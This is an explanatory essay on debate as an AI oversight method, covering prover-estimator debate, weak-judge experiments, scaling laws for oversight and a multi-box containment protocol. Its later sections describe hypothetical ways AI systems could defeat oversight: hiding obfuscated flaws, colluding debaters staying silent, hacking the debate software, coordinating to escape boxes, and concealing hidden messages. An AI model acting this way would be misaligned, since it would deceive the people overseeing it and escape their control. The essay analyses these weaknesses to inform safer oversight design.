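*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turned this idea into a training method. Two AIs each answer a question, and their answers may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each AI gains what the other loses. The method relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is right, an AI that trains against an equally capable opponent should learn to be honest, because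 it will lose when it lies.

Irving and his co-authors expected developers to hold debates during training and then use the AI's answers without a debate. A laboratory that doesn't trust its AI would have to hold a debate about every answer before letting that answer out of the box.

### From 1,024 pages to one line

Suppose the record of a drug trial has 1,024 pages, each listing 32 blood tests, one per line. The laboratory asks how many of the 32,768 tests showed signs of liver damage. The true number is 213, but Alice, the first AI, says 212, and Bob, the second, disputes it. Alice must give a count for each half of the record, and her two counts must add up to 212, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until only one line is left.

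| Halvings so far | Part in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pages 1–1,024 | 212 | 213 |
| 1 | Pages 513–1,024 | 111 | 112 |
| 2 | Pages 513–768 | 60 | 61 |
| 10 | Page 700 | 2 | 3 |
| 15 | Page 700, line 9 | 0 | 1 |

The judge reads line 9, finds an enzyme level of 310 where the normal limit is 40, and rules against Alice. To reach this ruling, the judge needs to read only one line and check 15 additions. If Alice had told the truth, all her counts would have been right, and any line Bob led the judge to would have matched her count.

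Bob's win shows that 212 is wrong, but not what the right number is. The laboratory gets the right number only if Alice gives it at the start because she expects to lose with any other.

Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers. They also imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is in a lemma on page 1729. That commits her to where the first mistake is, so she can't switch to a new objection whenever Bob answers one. The dispute might end with a single inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints", which a judge could check for logic without knowing what the words mean. Irving and colleagues expect this to make readers uneasy, and it should, because a sentence full of unfamiliar terms can look logical and still be flawed.

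### The theorem and its assumptions

A polynomial-time judge does work that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues prove that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many statements gives the right answer. Researchers believe, but haven't proved, that many of these problems are far beyond what such a judge could solve alone.

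Let q be the question and H the judge's final check. If one AI supplies a solution x, the judge can settle whether there is an x that passes H(q, x). An opponent who may answer with any y makes the test stricter, because x must now survive every possible y. With more statements, Alice's claim is true exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …).

In words, Alice can choose an opening and then answer each of Bob's replies so that the judge finally sides with her, whatever Bob says. With 100 statements and two options for each, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible debates, but the judge needs to see only one, because each side has already chosen its best line of argument. Similarly, a beginner at the board game Go who can only count the score can tell which of two masters won, and so learn something about moves the beginner could never have judged.

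The theorem makes strong assumptions:

- Both AIs have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.
- Each AI cares only about winning, and one wins exactly when the other loses.
- The judge suits the problem and makes no mistakes.
- The debate can be as long as the problem requires, within a polynomial limit.

The judge must also be able to trust the evidence. If Alice could forge line 9, narrowing the dispute to that line would not help the judge. Irving and colleagues add that halving works badly for random processes. In a simulation of how a disease spreads, Alice could choose the random events so that every step looked plausible but the final result was extremely unlikely.

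They call the theorem an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They ran their own experiment on a much smaller problem, identifying handwritten digits. A judge program that saw six random pixels of an image named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. Two AIs that could see the whole image, one honest and one lying, then each named a digit and took turns revealing pixels, and the judge chose between the two digits. The honest AI won on 88.9 per cent of images. Choosing between two digits is easier than choosing among ten, but the liar was counted as winning an image if any of the nine possible false digits fooled the judge. When the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, the honest AI won on only 74.4 per cent of images, so much of the benefit came from making the liar commit to one answer.

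### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob won the debate about blood tests because he knew which half contained the error, but an honest debater may not know where the error is. In tests with human debaters and judges, which Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update* (2020), a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They had no fix for these "obfuscated arguments", according to their summary at the start of BlueDot's *Debate Update*, an audio version of the post.

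Prime numbers provide an example. If n is an odd prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1. For n = 91, the remainder is 64, so 91 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal that 91 is 7 × 13. For a number with hundreds of digits, related tests are still quick, but finding the factors may be practically impossible. Alice can claim that such a number is prime, divide all the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and say that none contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these statements is false but not which one. If he picks a range that has no factor in it, Alice's claim about that range will be true.

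Suppose an argument has one flaw, each round splits the disputed part into ten, and there are six rounds. If Bob has to guess which part contains the flaw each time, he will find it in one debate in a million. The judge can't accept his word that the argument is flawed, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound one. An AI defending a dangerous molecule could exploit this by giving a safety case with thousands of steps, one of which is wrong in a way that even the AI can't pinpoint.

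### Putting probabilities on the pieces

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into pieces, but Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each piece is to be true. Alice then chooses a piece and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and they continue with that piece.

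If one of ten pieces is false and nobody knows which, Bob can say that the whole claim is false and that each piece has a 0.9 chance of being true. These estimates are consistent, since exactly one piece is false. Suppose the judge can check the piece that Alice picks, and she says that Bob's estimate for it is too low. She gains 0.1 if the piece is true and loses 0.9 if it is false, so her average gain is

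0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

She also can't profit from a flaw she can't locate. In a debate with several rounds, the protocol compares Bob's estimate for each claim with his estimates for that claim's pieces in the next round, and a human judges the last claim.

If all ten pieces are true and Alice knows it, she gains 0.1 by saying that Bob's estimate is too low. The rewards grow each round, so an honest Alice can make up for earlier losses once Bob's estimates become inconsistent or the judge contradicts them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that she comes out ahead if she can answer every question in her breakdown and her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each piece has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of changing. They leave open whether stability is necessary.

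For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works. At least a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so if each has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of overturning it is at most 4 per cent, which gives the argument a ρ of 4. In a chain of ten essential steps, each step can have a 90 per cent chance of being right while the conclusion is certainly wrong, so ρ is 10. If the protocol is set for a ρ of 4, an honest Alice who can offer only the chain has no guarantee of winning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because the protocol can't distinguish a sound chain from an obfuscated one. They suggest that debaters might prove mathematical steps in Lean and debate only the less exact claims.

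Stability also reduces the training needed. With six rounds, ten pieces per round and a ρ of 4, developers would need very roughly 4,000 (4⁶) debates to get a useful signal, compared with a million (10⁶) if Bob guesses.

The protection against a dishonest Alice doesn't require stability, but it has other limits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable Bob exists and needs computing effort comparable to Alice's if each claim splits into only a few pieces. The bound on his effort contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of pieces. This factor is 64 for two pieces and about a billion for ten. Their proof needs the true answers to construct Bob, so it doesn't show that ordinary training would find him.

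The guarantee also holds only on average, so it gives Alice a reason to answer correctly across many questions but doesn't ensure that the judge reaches the right verdict on any particular one. That may be enough for training, but a gatekeeper has to decide about a specific molecule. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the original main theorem, which had defined stability incorrectly. The three researchers who found and fixed the error are now co-authors.

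### Experiments with weaker judges

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) was the largest early comparison, with 128 questions from each of nine tasks, including reading comprehension, mathematics, logic and questions about images. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued for one of two answers, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones, such as GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Gemma.

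Judges reached more correct verdicts with debate than with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer. Consultancy is an easy standard to beat, because half the consultants were assigned the wrong answer. Judges also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, but giving the judge the article helped more. On tasks where everyone had the same information, weaker judges did little or no better with debate than alone.

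Kenton and colleagues also tested the case where the AI chooses which answer to argue for, as a boxed AI would. When it argued alone, judges believed it equally often whether it was right or wrong. When a second AI argued against it, judges were much better at rejecting its wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting its right ones. This is the best result in the study for a gatekeeper, since accepting a wrong answer usually does more harm than rejecting a right one.

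Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how the success of oversight depends on the gap in ability between the overseer and the AI it oversees. They measured general ability by Elo, a rating system from chess, using scores from a public site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A lead of 400 points means winning about ten votes in eleven. They had models of different strengths play four games against each other, fitted curves to the results, and estimated how often an overseer would succeed against an AI 400 points stronger.

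| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy among six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a malicious change to a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest figure, but a judge would be right half the time by tossing a coin, so debate adds almost nothing at this gap. All four figures also assume the best possible chain of intermediate overseers, in which each model checks a slightly stronger one. The models in the study's list spanned only 274 points, from a small Llama model to ChatGPT-4o, so the 400-point estimates extrapolate beyond what Engels and colleagues observed. Results within the tested range were more hopeful. On three of four sets of debate questions, models with greater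 general ability were better judges, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them.

Human judges may benefit more than these model judges did. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with language models, all on ten scientific and technological discoveries. If the difference in its title holds generally, experiments that use models in place of people underestimate how much debate helps, and a laboratory can't save its chemist's time by having a small model judge for her. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favourable to weak judges. The two findings may be compatible, because rewards only need to be right on average to improve a model.

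Neither Kenton's team nor Engels's team trained its debaters to win. The theory is about AIs that have learned to exploit every weakness in the judge and in each other, so these experiments test the theory only indirectly.

### When both sides want the same answer

Debate protects the judge only if Bob tries to win. Suppose both AIs aim to have the laboratory make a harmful molecule. Alice proposes it, Bob raises two minor objections about cost, and Alice answers them well. The judge sees what looks like an ordinary debate and approves the molecule.

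Suppose winning the debate is worth 1 to Bob, the molecule's release is worth V to him, and his silence raises the chance of release by p. If he would win by exposing the danger and lose by staying silent, he will stay silent whenever pV is greater than 1. Developers can set the reward for winning, but V depends on Bob's aims, which they couldn't determine in the first place.

Irving and colleagues made the game zero-sum partly to prevent collusion. If both AIs earned a reward for seeming honest, they could back up each other's lies. They also worry that Alice might hack the debate software so that both sides win forever. Bob could win by reporting the attempt, but he has no reason to report it if the hack would benefit him too.

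The design makes this problem harder to avoid. If Alice is much more capable than Bob, she can tell lies he can't refute, so the two should be evenly matched. The easiest way to match them is to use the same model for both. But two copies probably have the same aims and could coordinate without exchanging a message, like the AIs in Christiano's question-by-question scheme. Using a model from another company makes a shared aim less likely, though leading models still make many of the same honest mistakes. A weaker model the laboratory trusts would have no motive to collude, but it might miss whatever Alice has hidden.

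Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activity from earlier steps, which should make deliberate lies easy to discover. This gives Bob better evidence but no new reason to use it. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge, but do not study this problem.

Bob can be useful even if nobody trusts him. If the judge can check an objection, it counts whatever Bob's motives are, just as a yes from Christiano's filter does, but nobody should be reassured when he raises no objection. The laboratory could plant known flaws in some of Alice's answers and count how many Bob reports. This would reveal carelessness or a lack of ability, but if Bob can tell the planted flaws from Alice's own, he could report only the planted ones.

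### Several boxes that check one another

*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) removes the human judge. Several very different superintelligent AIs are kept in separate boxes. They can't talk to people, and they can contact each other only through a shared record that only they can use. There, an AI can submit a proof that it is aligned, meaning it has the aims people want it to have. An automatic description of its hardware and software accompanies the proof. AIs can also request changes to themselves, evaluate other AIs' proofs and requests, and report hidden messages. They can't see one another's evaluations.

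The protocol looks for the largest "consistent group", a set of AIs in which every pair agrees on at least a certain share of items. It treats the group's majority view as the truth. AIs gain reputation when they match this view and lose it when they don't. An AI leaves its box once it has a high reputation and several other high-reputation AIs have accepted its proof. Negozio compares this to a professor whose students claim that a flat tyre made them miss an exam. The professor separates them and asks each one which tyre it was. Honest students will agree, while liars who haven't prepared will give different answers.

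A theorem supports the comparison, assuming that each honest AI makes independent errors on fewer than half of the items. If at least one of two AIs is dishonest, they agree on each item with a probability of exactly one half. If honest AIs are wrong 10 per cent of the time, two of them agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 per cent, of items. With ten AIs and a threshold of 66 per cent agreement, the theorem guarantees at least a 99 per cent chance of identifying exactly the honest ones after 203 items.

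The theorem depends mainly on its assumption about dishonest AIs, which is hard to believe. Suppose half of the submitted proofs are valid, four AIs are honest, and the other six accept every proof because they want AIs to get out. Each of the six agrees with an honest AI about half the time, as the theorem assumes, but they always agree with one another. They therefore form the largest consistent group, and the honest AIs lose reputation whenever they reject a bad proof. The six don't need to communicate, because they share a motive and "accept whatever gets us out" is an obvious choice for all of them. This weakens Negozio's argument that dishonest AIs couldn't settle on the same false definition of "aligned" because there are infinitely many to choose from.

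An AI that evaluates everything honestly except one crucial proof is even harder to detect. It agrees with the honest AIs about as often as they agree with one another, so it joins their group and earns a high reputation. The theorem doesn't cover this AI, because the AI is dishonest but doesn't disagree at random.

The rule against hidden messages has a similar gap. The protocol shuts down any AI caught sending one and gives a large reward to the AI that reports it. Negozio argues that nobody receives a message that goes undetected. But the recipient might understand the message and not report it if cooperating with the sender is worth more than the reward.

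Negozio leaves open how to build AIs that are different enough, or boxes that can contain them, and concedes that using more boxes increases the risk of escape.

A laboratory that only wants a molecule can use a much safer part of the idea. It can show the same design to several isolated models, ask each for specific flaws, and have people check every flaw reported. If the models aren't independent, they will find fewer flaws, but their agreement won't cause anything to be released.
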